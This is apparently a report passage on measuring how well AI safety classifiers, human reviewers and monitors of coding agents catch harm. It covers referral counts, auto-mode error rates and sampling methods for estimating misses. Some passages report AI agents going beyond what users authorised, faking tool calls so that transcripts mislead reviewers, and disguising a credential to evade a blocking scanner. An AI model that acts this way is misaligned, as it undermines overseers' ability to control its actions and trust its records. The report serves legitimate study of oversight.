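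After the attack, O'Leary said that OpenAI had already relaxed its referral criteria, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence, and that experts in mental health and behaviour now helped with difficult cases. The company also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems. British Columbia nevertheless sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the suspect's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Without the chats, outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers applied the old criteria correctly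 or whether the criteria were too strict.

The case is a strong reason to reexamine the referral threshold, but it can't establish an error rate for either action. It shows that one banned account broke the rules, but not how many other banned users had done nothing wrong. If referrals should catch anyone who later attacks, it also shows that their miss rate was above zero. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many reviewed users later committed violence and how many of those OpenAI had referred. The public also heard about this account because of the attack, while thousands of similar accounts whose owners never hurt anyone go unreported.

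To see why those other accounts matter, consider an invented case in which OpenAI reviews 10,000 accounts for violent content, and five belong to people who will carry out an attack.

| | Strict criteria | Looser criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts referred to the police | 50 | 500 |
| Future attackers among them | 1 | 3 |
| Future attackers missed | 4 | 2 |
| Other people referred | 49 | 497 |

The looser criteria catch two more attackers and send the police the names of 448 more people who would not have attacked anyone. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the police do with the names and how often they can prevent an attack. A single missed attacker is consistent with the figures in either column and with many other possible figures.

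Referrals are also unusually hard to mark as right or wrong. If the police intervene and no attack follows, the referral may have prevented one, or the person may never have planned one. OpenAI could have a second group of experts check whether each referral met its criteria, which would measure how consistently reviewers apply the rules but not how well the rules predict violence.

The published figures are mostly counts. OpenAI's count of more than 200 police referrals has no baseline and, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes, no breakdown by outcome or place. For child safety, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives an exact count of 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. But OpenAI has explained that several reports can concern the same user or piece of content, so this is not a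 count of people, and it doesn't show how many reports were mistaken.

OpenAI is also adding automatic actions. According to Bot Mutiny, ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. A novelist working on a murder scene could have a chat ended, and later an account paused, without planning any violence. OpenAI has not published how many chats it has ended or accounts it has paused. Its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026 and include what the company calls relevant data. To calculate precision for bans, pauses and referrals, readers would need the number of cases for each action and the results of checking a random sample of those cases.

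## Measuring escalation to a second classifier or a person

In 2013, new security software at the American retailer Target detected malware that criminals had installed to steal customers' card details. According to *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a security team in Bangalore saw the alert and escalated it to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that feature off. An evaluation of the software would count this attack as detected, although the alert did not stop it.

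Unlike a block, an escalation has no effect until a second classifier or a person acts on it, so the first classifier's detection rate is only an upper limit on the share of harm that escalation can stop.

### From an alert to a stopped harm

Let $d$ be the share of harmful items that the first classifier escalates, and $s$ the share of those that the reviewer recognises in time:

$$\text{share of harm stopped} = d \times s, \qquad s = c \times t \times r$$

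The share $s$ has three parts because a reviewer has to open the case ($c$), open it early enough to prevent the harm ($t$), and recognise it as harmful ($r$). Each part is measured only on the harmful cases that passed the previous step, so the formula holds even if the steps affect one another.

Classifier A, from the earlier example, escalated 300 of 1,000 harmful exchanges in a queue of 10,000. Suppose the reviewers have time for 6,000 cases and choose them at random. They open three quarters of the harmful ones in time and recognise 80% of those:

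$$0.30 \times 0.60 \times 0.75 \times 0.80 = 0.108$$

The escalations stop 108 harmful exchanges, about a third of those that A flagged.

When reviewers are short of time, a more sensitive classifier can reduce the number of harmful exchanges they stop. If the company lowers the escalation threshold, the queue might double to 20,000 and include 30 more harmful exchanges. The detection rate for escalations rises from 30% to 33%. But the reviewers now open only 30% of the queue, so they see 99 harmful exchanges instead of 180, and the number they stop falls from 108 to 59. Reading the highest-scoring cases first would avoid this loss, because the new cases would go to the back of the queue.

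*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a 2026 survey, defines the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. In the example, this rate rises from 40% to 70%. The survey also defines a measure of how far analysts' accuracy drops during a shift, which matters here because $r$ may be lower in the eighth hour than in the first.

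The effect of a delay in review depends on whether the system holds the action in the meantime. If a coding agent pauses until somebody approves a command, every review is in time, but the user has to wait. If a chatbot has already shown its answer, a reviewer can only limit what happens next, for example by suspending the account. If 1,000 cases are ahead in the queue and the team clears 200 an hour, a reviewer gets to a new case after five hours, which may still be soon enough to stop a week-long fraud.

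Reviewers also make mistakes with harmless cases. If they opened all 9,700 of A's harmless escalations and wrongly stopped 1%, 97 harmless exchanges would go unanswered, about as many as the 100 that A blocks automatically.

### Claude Code's two-stage classifier

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for both stages of auto mode, a monitor for coding agents. The second stage rechecks only the calls that the first stage flags. Each call waits for the result, so $c$ and $t$ are both 100%.

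| | Harmless calls flagged | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column comes from 10,000 tool calls made while Anthropic's employees used Claude Code. The second comes from 52 cases in which the agent, trying to help, went beyond what the user had authorised. The third comes from 1,000 machine-generated attempts to send data somewhere it shouldn't go.

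These rates measure the second stage's accuracy on the cases it receives. Of 10,000 harmless calls, the first stage flags 850 and the second still blocks 40, so the second stage clears about 95% of the false alerts. Of 100 overeager actions, the first stage flags about 93 and the full pipeline blocks 83. The second stage therefore lets through about 11% of the overeager actions it receives, compared with about 4% of the synthetic leaks.

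A first-stage alert leads only to another check, as in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, so treating 8.5% as the rate of wrongful blocks would overstate that rate about twentyfold.

The miss rate is uncertain because 17% of 52 is about nine actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 11% for the second stage is based on five or six actions, so its interval is about 5% to 23%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards. It omits overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the classifier to catch.

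Pooling the two sets of dangerous actions would have given a much larger sample and a miss rate of 6.3%, but the synthetic leaks would have accounted for nearly all of that figure. Anthropic reports the sets separately and calls the 17% "the honest number".

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every fix it tried did more harm than good. A variant that received only the tool calls, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

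### What a wrong block costs an agent

Even at a 0.4% false-positive rate, most blocks could be mistakes. If one checked call in 500 were dangerous, about 2% of the first stage's flags and about 29% of the final blocks would be correct.

Longer sessions are also more likely to contain a wrongful block. If errors are independent, about 33% of sessions with 100 harmless checked calls would contain at least one ($1 - 0.996^{100}$), and all of those sessions would fail if every block ended the session. In auto mode, a wrongful block usually leads only to a retry, which Anthropic says makes false positives "survivable".

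The more important measure is how often wrongful blocks stop the agent altogether, which happens after three in a row or twenty in a session. If errors were independent, three in a row would occur in about one in 160,000 sessions of 100 calls. But an agent's second attempt often resembles its first. If each retry after a wrongful block had a 50% chance of being blocked too, roughly 10% of these sessions would stop. The 0.4% rate is compatible with both results, so Anthropic would have to count stopped sessions to learn which is closer.

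Retries can also help a dangerous action get through. If an agent tried three versions of the same dangerous action and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, the chance of at least one miss would be 43%. Auto mode reduces this risk by telling the agent to look for a safer approach instead of working around the block. Researchers studying how to supervise untrusted AI systems make the same general point that how much a monitor protects depends on the response to its alarms.

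OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may work without asking permission. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Without the reviewer, the agent would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions.

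OpenAI reports approval rates of 99.1% for actions that need review and 99.93% for all actions. In the illustration, the reviewer denies about 1% of the actions it examines and 0.07% of everything the agent does. Both denial rates are flag rates, not false-positive rates. To measure misses, OpenAI tested the reviewer on synthetic cases, where it caught 90.3% of the overeager actions.

### How the denominator changes the miss rate

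Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without consulting the classifier, because developers can normally review and reverse such edits through version control. The classifier's miss rate therefore leaves out any harm done through those edits.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling a stale job when similar jobs belonged to other people. The tasks also involved deleting branches, restarting services and removing old files. The researchers recorded 253 actions that changed something and compared each with a fixed list of what the user had authorised.

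| Actions counted | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| Actions that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

Users can see from the 81.0% how often auto mode let an unsafe action through in this test, and engineers can see from the 70.3% how well the classifier judged what it received. Improving the classifier could have prevented at most 64 of the 115 misses. To prevent the other 51, Anthropic would have to send more edits to the classifier. Counting the exempt edits raises the miss rate but lowers the false-positive rate, so a developer who chose the more flattering denominator for each could report a 70.3% miss rate and a 19.8% false-positive rate.

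The file edits were so common partly because of the test environment. The agent often couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a stored file, so it edited the file that listed them. In an ordinary software project, file edits would probably make up a smaller share of dangerous actions. If 10% were file edits that the classifier didn't check, and it missed 17% of the rest, the overall miss rate would be about 25%.

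Ji and colleagues warn against comparing either of their rates directly with Anthropic's 17%. Their requests put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side to test the boundary between them, whereas Anthropic collected mistakes from everyday work. Their safety labels also came from a language model, which matched a human checker on 44 of 50 actions. Still, the 95% interval for their overall miss rate, 73.8% to 87.4%, is far above Anthropic's 17%, so the miss rate depends heavily on the kind of request.

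The share of tasks that the agent completed safely reflects the combined effect of misses, wrongful blocks and retries. It rose from 29.7% (38 tasks) without auto mode to 32.8% (42 tasks) with it. Auto mode increased safe completion when the agent had to restart services, made no difference for tasks involving jobs or branches, and slightly reduced it when the agent had to remove old files.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and reported in August 2026 that this cut the miss rate from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode. But without auto mode, only 0.09% of attempts on average had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the test is better evidence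 of the models' resistance than of the monitor's effectiveness.

### What a reviewer can see

A reviewer may also miss harm because the command looks harmless. For example, `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but what it deletes depends on instructions in another file. If those instructions also delete the user's source code, a reviewer who reads only the command won't know.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shall We Approve?* with pairs of tasks that had the same request and command, except that in one task the command ran a tool that secretly destroyed a file. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the safe ones. On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, 14.8% ended in harm. The researchers used other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, so these rates don't describe the product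 Anthropic ships.

They then replaced auto mode's classifier with a reviewer that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and reads a summary of its effects. The agent and the reviewing model stayed the same. Harmful outcomes fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the paired tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER. Wrongful blocks on the safe tasks fell from 3.9% to 2.0%.

A stricter reviewer would not have achieved this. In a separate comparison outside Claude Code, a reviewer without the summary blocked 61.8% of safe tasks and still let 17.6% of dangerous ones end in harm. Adding the summary cut these figures to 1.0% and 7.8%. The method can't undo effects outside the isolated copy, such as a sent email, so the researchers disabled network access while the command ran.

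People face the same problem when a permission prompt shows only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt. In 31, the prompt didn't make the consequences clear. Some reports belong to both groups.

### How well people approve an agent's actions

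Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode improves on running an agent with no checks but is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. It is hard to tell from approval rates how many people review that carefully. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but most prompts are for routine commands. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of prompts.

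Anthropic therefore commissioned a test with planted commands. An outside research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through the session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals are enough to reconstruct how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

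| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having these testers check everything auto mode allowed would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. They caught 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If they had caught the missed commands at their overall rate, they would have made about 16 extra catches instead of six. A company therefore has to measure a second reviewer on the cases that the first one gets wrong.

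Asking the testers to confirm auto mode's blocks would have been much worse. If they had made the same decisions, they would have approved 800 of the 937 blocked commands, and only 13% of the dangerous commands would have been stopped. People would probably be more careful if they were warned that a classifier had blocked the command, but this study didn't test that.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is a likely reason, but the later group may also have included more careless testers, because people who rush through prompts reach their fiftieth sooner.

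The 13.6% detection rate may not apply to developers in general. Anthropic paid for the study and published it to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a practice environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything they cared about. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the results don't cover ambiguous requests like those of Ji and colleagues. Anthropic doesn't state how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, auto mode's 89% depends on far fewer than 1,053 independent decisions. It also doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands, so their overall accuracy can't be compared. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

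Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't make an agent safe. He also pointed out that auto mode still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asked for more independent evidence on prompt injection.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they don't show how common serious harm was across all sessions. If the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions but 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have been slightly more common per session with auto mode (0.072% against 0.063%). Users also chose their own mode, and those who prefer manual approval may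 do riskier work.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) describes a survey in which 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. Knowing about past security incidents wasn't associated with more careful approval. The answers are self-reported and don't give an error rate, but they suggest that a company can't assume that good code reviewers are also good at approving commands.

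### False alarms, rare threats and delay

Reviewers may become less careful because most of what they see is harmless, as Axelsson expected of security analysts. But a drop in precision as false alarms increase doesn't by itself show that analysts are getting worse. Suppose an analyst confirms 80% of real attacks and 10% of false alarms. If half of the alarms are false, 89% of the confirmed cases are real. If 86% of the alarms are false, that share falls to 57%, even though the analyst is just as good at judging each alarm. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* compared these same two proportions of false alarms and measured analysts' detection rate and speed as well as their precision.

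Analysts also use "false alarm" to mean different things. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 people at seven security centres, and the "99%" in their study's title is one analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false. Most of these false alarms were "benign triggers", where the tool correctly found what it was looking for but there was an innocent explanation. One company that sold tables set off an alarm for database attacks whenever it sold a "drop table", because the phrase is also a command for deleting data. A better classifier won't remove such alarms if the rule itself is too broad. Some analysts who monitored networks for outside clients also felt pressure to escalate too much, and passed on doubtful alarms because they were afraid of missing something.

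Analysts can decide accurately when they have time to concentrate. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts at a European security centre six cases based on real alarms from their workplace. The analysts decided correctly 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. A company that uses reviewers' explanations to retrain a classifier or rewrite its rules could therefore introduce errors even when the decisions were right. The study covers one centre, and its participants knew they were doing an exercise, so accuracy may be lower on a busy shift.

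Reviewers may also miss more harmful cases when those cases are rare. Psychologists have found that people searching for something, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, tend to miss it more often when it seldom appears, which they call the prevalence effect. A reviewer who recognises 90% of harmful cases in a test where half the cases are harmful may therefore recognise far fewer in a real queue where 3% are. To measure $r$ realistically, a company can plant known harmful cases in the queue at about the usual rate without telling reviewers which they are. It needs a fair number of them, because even if reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted cases, the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 87%.

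Long-term data on reviewers is scarce, but Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less, which suggests that they were checking less carefully. But the researchers had no direct measure of code quality, so approvals may have risen because the code improved.

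The median time before a review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. Yu, Jia and colleagues think the code probably spent longer in the queue and people spent less time examining it. When a system acts before the review, such a delay would lower $t$ even if reviewers recognised as many harmful cases as before.

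## Measuring log-only alerts and estimating what was missed

A log-only alert has no immediate effect, so a company can tolerate far more mistakes in a log than among its blocks. In classifier A's log, only 100 of the 50,000 alerts (0.2%) concern harmful exchanges. That share is still about 19 times the share in traffic with no alert, which makes the log a good place to start an investigation. If a reviewer catches a user asking for malware, the reviewer can use the log to choose which of that user's earlier exchanges to read first.

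Anthropic had no such log for the chats described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so it had to go back to the raw transcripts and run a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message people had sent. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Reading flagged transcripts shows how often the flags were right, but not what Sonnet 5 missed.

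Logs can also show trends, but the number of alerts is a poor guide to them. If the harmful exchanges in A's log doubled from 100 to 200, the number of alerts would rise only from 50,000 to 50,100, which is too small a change to stand out. The company has to label some of the alerts to see that harmful exchanges have doubled.

Companies also use log-only alerts to try out a rule before they let it block anything.

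### Which cases get labels

Reviewers label the cases a classifier escalates, and users contest some of the blocks, but usually nobody checks what the system only logged or let through. If a company calculated a detection rate from only these labels, the result would be close to 100%, because the company would know about hardly any of the harmful cases the classifier missed.

Banks have a similar problem with fraud. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) explains that investigators can check only a limited number of alerts, and that a bank learns about other fraudulent payments only if customers report them, perhaps days later. Unlike a customer who loses money, someone who gets a weapon recipe from a chatbot has no reason to report it.

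A company that blocks an agent's command also loses information, because it can't observe what the command would have done. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives a similar example of a judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial, so nobody finds out whether the defendant would have turned up in court.

Medical researchers call the error that comes from checking mostly positive results verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* illustrates it with 500 invented patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 patients, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. It looks normal in the other 400, of whom 40 have a biopsy and five have cancer. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But the 75 biopsies stand for 100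 patients and the 40 stand for 400. Scaling up both groups gives a much lower detection rate:

$$\frac{50 \times \frac{100}{75}}{50 \times \frac{100}{75} + 5 \times \frac{400}{40}} = \frac{66.7}{116.7} \approx 57\%$$

Even this figure is uncertain because it depends on only five missed cancers. The 95% interval for 5 out of 40 runs from about 4% to 27%, so the scan's detection rate could be from 38% to 80%. The correction also assumes that the 40 patients were typical of everyone with a normal scan, but doctors may have ordered biopsies for the patients who worried them. A company with a log of its traffic can avoid this second problem by randomly choosing which cases to review.

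### Sampling each group

The company first splits a period's traffic into groups according to what the system did. It then draws a random sample from each group and asks people to label it, without telling them which group each exchange came from. Finally, it scales up the number of harmful exchanges in each sample. If group $g$ contains $N_g$ exchanges and reviewers find $h_g$ harmful ones among the $n_g$ they label, the estimate is:

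$$\hat{H}_g = N_g \times \frac{h_g}{n_g}$$

For classifier A, typical results might look like this:

| Group | Exchanges | Labelled | Harmful ones found | Estimated harmful | Range at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 600 | 600 | 500 | 500 | Exact |
| Escalated | 10,000 | 2,000 | 60 | 300 | 230–380 |
| Logged only | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 100 | 50–180 |
| No alert | 939,400 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | Up to 940 |

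The last row is the difficult one. A actually missed 100 exchanges in this group, but a random sample of 3,000 has about a 73% chance of containing none of them. By the calculation that gave the minimum of 59 items for a 5% false-positive budget, a clean sample of 3,000 shows with 95% confidence only that at most about 0.1% of the group is harmful. That leaves room for about 940 misses among the 939,400 exchanges. Taking the other estimates at face value, A's pooled detection rate could be as low as

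$$\frac{900}{900 + 940} \approx 49\%$$

or as high as 100%. The true value is 90%.

Uncertainty about misses affects every detection rate but not precision. The detection rate for blocks could be anywhere from 27% to 56%, but the company knows that exactly 83% of its blocks were correct. The false-positive rates also barely change, because a few hundred extra misses hardly alter the number of harmless exchanges. A company can therefore know quite well how its blocks affect harmless users but very little about how much harm gets past them.

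More labels help only slowly, because reviewers would have to read about 94,000 unflagged exchanges to find even ten of A's 100 misses.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, estimated how often AI scanners detect flaws in benchmarks for AI agents. They aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, then weighted the results to match the full set. After people had checked 167 of 895 transcripts for one scanner, which used GPT-5.4 to look for broken tools, its estimated detection rate was 74%, with an interval from 42% to 100%. The researchers calculated that a usable estimate needs about 100 confirmed flaws. If 10% of transcripts have a flaw, finding that many by random sampling means reading about 1,000 transcripts. The graders could see the scanners' verdicts, which may have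 made them agree with the scanners more often.

#### When the labels are wrong

Mistakes by the labellers matter most where harm is rarest. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest uses a language model to label a daily sample of posts. If the true share of violations is $\theta$, and the labeller recognises a share $r$ of them and wrongly marks a share $f$ of acceptable posts, the measured share is:

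$$\theta_{\text{measured}} = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

When 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a labeller that mislabels 0.1% of acceptable content produces about as many false violations as there are real ones.

The effect is even worse in A's unflagged traffic. The same 0.1% error rate would produce about three mistakes in the sample of 3,000. Each labelled exchange represents 313 exchanges, so the company would report about 940 misses, nearly all of them false. If the company knows $r$ and $f$, it can solve the equation for $\theta$, but here it would have to know $f$ to within a few thousandths of a percentage point. It is more practical to have a second expert check every exchange that the first labeller marks as harmful.

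### Sampling by score and planting test cases

Reviewers can find more misses by focusing on content that the classifier scored as somewhat risky. Pinterest gives posts a higher chance of selection if many people saw them and a safety model gave them a high risk score. To keep the estimate unbiased, a post that was twice as likely to enter the sample counts half as much. In three policy areas, adding the risk score raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

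The method works less well for ruling out misses. Suppose 80 of A's 100 misses are in the highest-scoring tenth of the unflagged traffic, and reviewers take 2,500 of their 3,000 labels from that tenth. They would find about two misses, where a plain random sample would probably find none. But they would have only 500 labels for the other 845,000 exchanges, and even if none of those were misses, there could still be about 5,000 misses in that traffic. A new kind of attack that the classifier scores very low would be in that part of the traffic.

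Relying too heavily on the score to select posts can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, selecting posts in proportion to the score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times wider again, because a few low-scoring posts then had very large weights in the estimate.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, Amazon, 2026) recommends splitting the data into groups and sampling by score within each. On a set of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way gave an estimate as precise as about 900 random labels would. On a different set of digits, sampling by score without the groups did better. The lowest error rate in the paper's six data sets was 0.44%, about 40 times the share of misses in A's unflagged traffic, so the savings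 in labels might not carry over to harm as rare as A's misses.

Planted test cases avoid the shortage of harmful examples. If a company adds 200 simulated attacks to its traffic and the classifier flags 180, the detection rate is 90%, with an interval from about 85% to 94%. This interval is far narrower than random sampling could give for A, but the estimate applies only to attacks like the planted ones and doesn't show how many real attacks there are. Mohl and colleagues used artificial flaws to develop their scanners but left them out of the accuracy figures.

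Planted cases should go through every stage of the system. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag simulated attacks but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer, and later filters can discard attacks that the monitors flagged.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI runs a monitor over the coding agents its employees use. The monitor reads each trajectory, the record of what an agent did on a task, after the fact, so an alert can start an investigation but can't stop the action. In March 2026 the company reported that the monitor had covered tens of millions of trajectories over five months and had raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) calculates from OpenAI's reporting that between 0.001% and 0.01%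 of trajectories went to review.

The absence of alerts at the highest level is reassuring only if the monitor would have detected such a case. The tens of millions of trajectories put no upper limit on the monitor's misses because nobody labelled them. The limit on A's misses in the example above came from 3,000 clean exchanges that people had labelled.

OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees had reported independently. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence of a high detection rate if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose agents misbehave 200 times, and 20 of those cases are obvious. Employees report the 20, and the monitor catches the same 20 plus 30 of the 180 subtle ones. Its detection rate is 25%, even though it flagged every case employees reported.

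The number of reports also matters. Even if employees came across a random sample of incidents, a monitor that caught all ten they reported could still have a detection rate as low as 74%.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. If those 50 were a random sample and all turned out to be harmless, as many as 5,800 of the week's flags could still be correct. But AI agents often do a first review at frontier AI companies, so the 50 are probably more suspicious than average. Prioritizing suspicious flags is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but the 50 then can't be used to estimate the precision of the other flags. Reviewing a small random sample as well would make that estimate possible.

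Some activity may never reach a monitor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's internal monitoring didn't cover traffic outside Claude Code or any calls by subagents (helpers that an agent starts). A sample of monitored traffic can't reveal harm elsewhere, so a company has to count unmonitored traffic as a separate group. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of model output they monitor for each type of deployment.

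Transcripts can also be false. In an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, agents learned to fake their tool calls, so the recorded commands no longer matched what the agents had done. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found such techniques in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. Even a careful reader could label a faked transcript harmless, so at least some labels should come from checking other records, such as a server's own logs.

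### From log-only to blocking

Network security teams have long tested rules by logging what those rules would have blocked. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes a simulation mode that records when the system would have stopped something but lets it through. Scarfone and Mell advise organisations to start with only a few sensors and with blocking turned off, because a new installation is likely to raise many false alarms until somebody tunes it.

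Security products still offer this choice, often for individual rules. Trend Micro's *Set up Intrusion Prevention* tells administrators to begin in "Detect" mode, which they can override for individual rules. CrowdSec, an open-source tool that bans suspicious internet addresses, can run a single rule in simulation. It then logs entries such as a one-hour ban marked "simulation", so an administrator can count the bans the rule would have imposed.

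An inline sensor can block traffic because the traffic passes through it, while a passive sensor receives only a copy. Check Point's *Moving From Detect to Prevent* warns that a passive sensor in "Prevent" mode logs "Prevent" even though the traffic continues. Counting those entries as blocks would overstate how many attacks the sensor stopped, so a log should record both the action the rule specified and the action that occurred.

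Shadow deployment, which Cunningham and colleagues used, applies the same idea to AI classifiers. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes how it caught an early mistake in a monitor that treats repeated text as a sign that an AI agent has made something up. On its first day in shadow mode, the monitor raised a false alarm about a star-rating field that around ten sources shared. With blocking switched on, the mistake would have recurred every day. The developer fixed the rule, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without an alert.

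Those 26 days are decent evidence that the fix worked, though false alarms could still occur on up to about 11% of days. Because the monitor flagged nothing, they don't show whether it would catch a real fabrication. The evidence for detection came from a separate offline test, in which the monitor caught all six faults.

Before a company lets a rule block cases, it should label a random sample of those the rule would have blocked, including some just above the threshold. It should also record which version of the rule produced each alert. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends such records because a change to a monitor can alter which cases reach people even when its users see no difference. The company can then switch on blocking for a small part of its traffic and compare the results with the log-only period.

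### What to measure again after the switch

A log-only trial can't show how people will react to being blocked, because users don't see log entries. Suppose A's blocking rule runs in log-only mode and would have stopped 500 harmful and 100 harmless exchanges, each from a different user. The company then turns blocking on. The 100 harmless users each try again with similar wording and are blocked again, while half of the 500 attackers reword their requests and get through. Now 500 of 700 blocks are correct, so precision drops from 83% to 71%. The number of harmful messages blocked is still 500, as in the trial, but only 250 attackers are stopped.

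| Figure | Why the log-only result may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| Flag rate | Retries raise it, and users who give up lower it |
| False-positive rate | Harmless users resend flagged requests or learn to avoid certain words |
| Precision | Harmless users and attackers respond differently |
| Detection rate | Each block tells attackers which wording to avoid |
| Harm prevented and work lost | Neither exists until the system blocks something |

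AI agents can react in the same way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential, and the model then disguised the credential to avoid detection. A log-only scanner would have recorded the original attempt without giving the model a reason to hide the next one, so its detection rate would have looked higher than that of a scanner that blocks.

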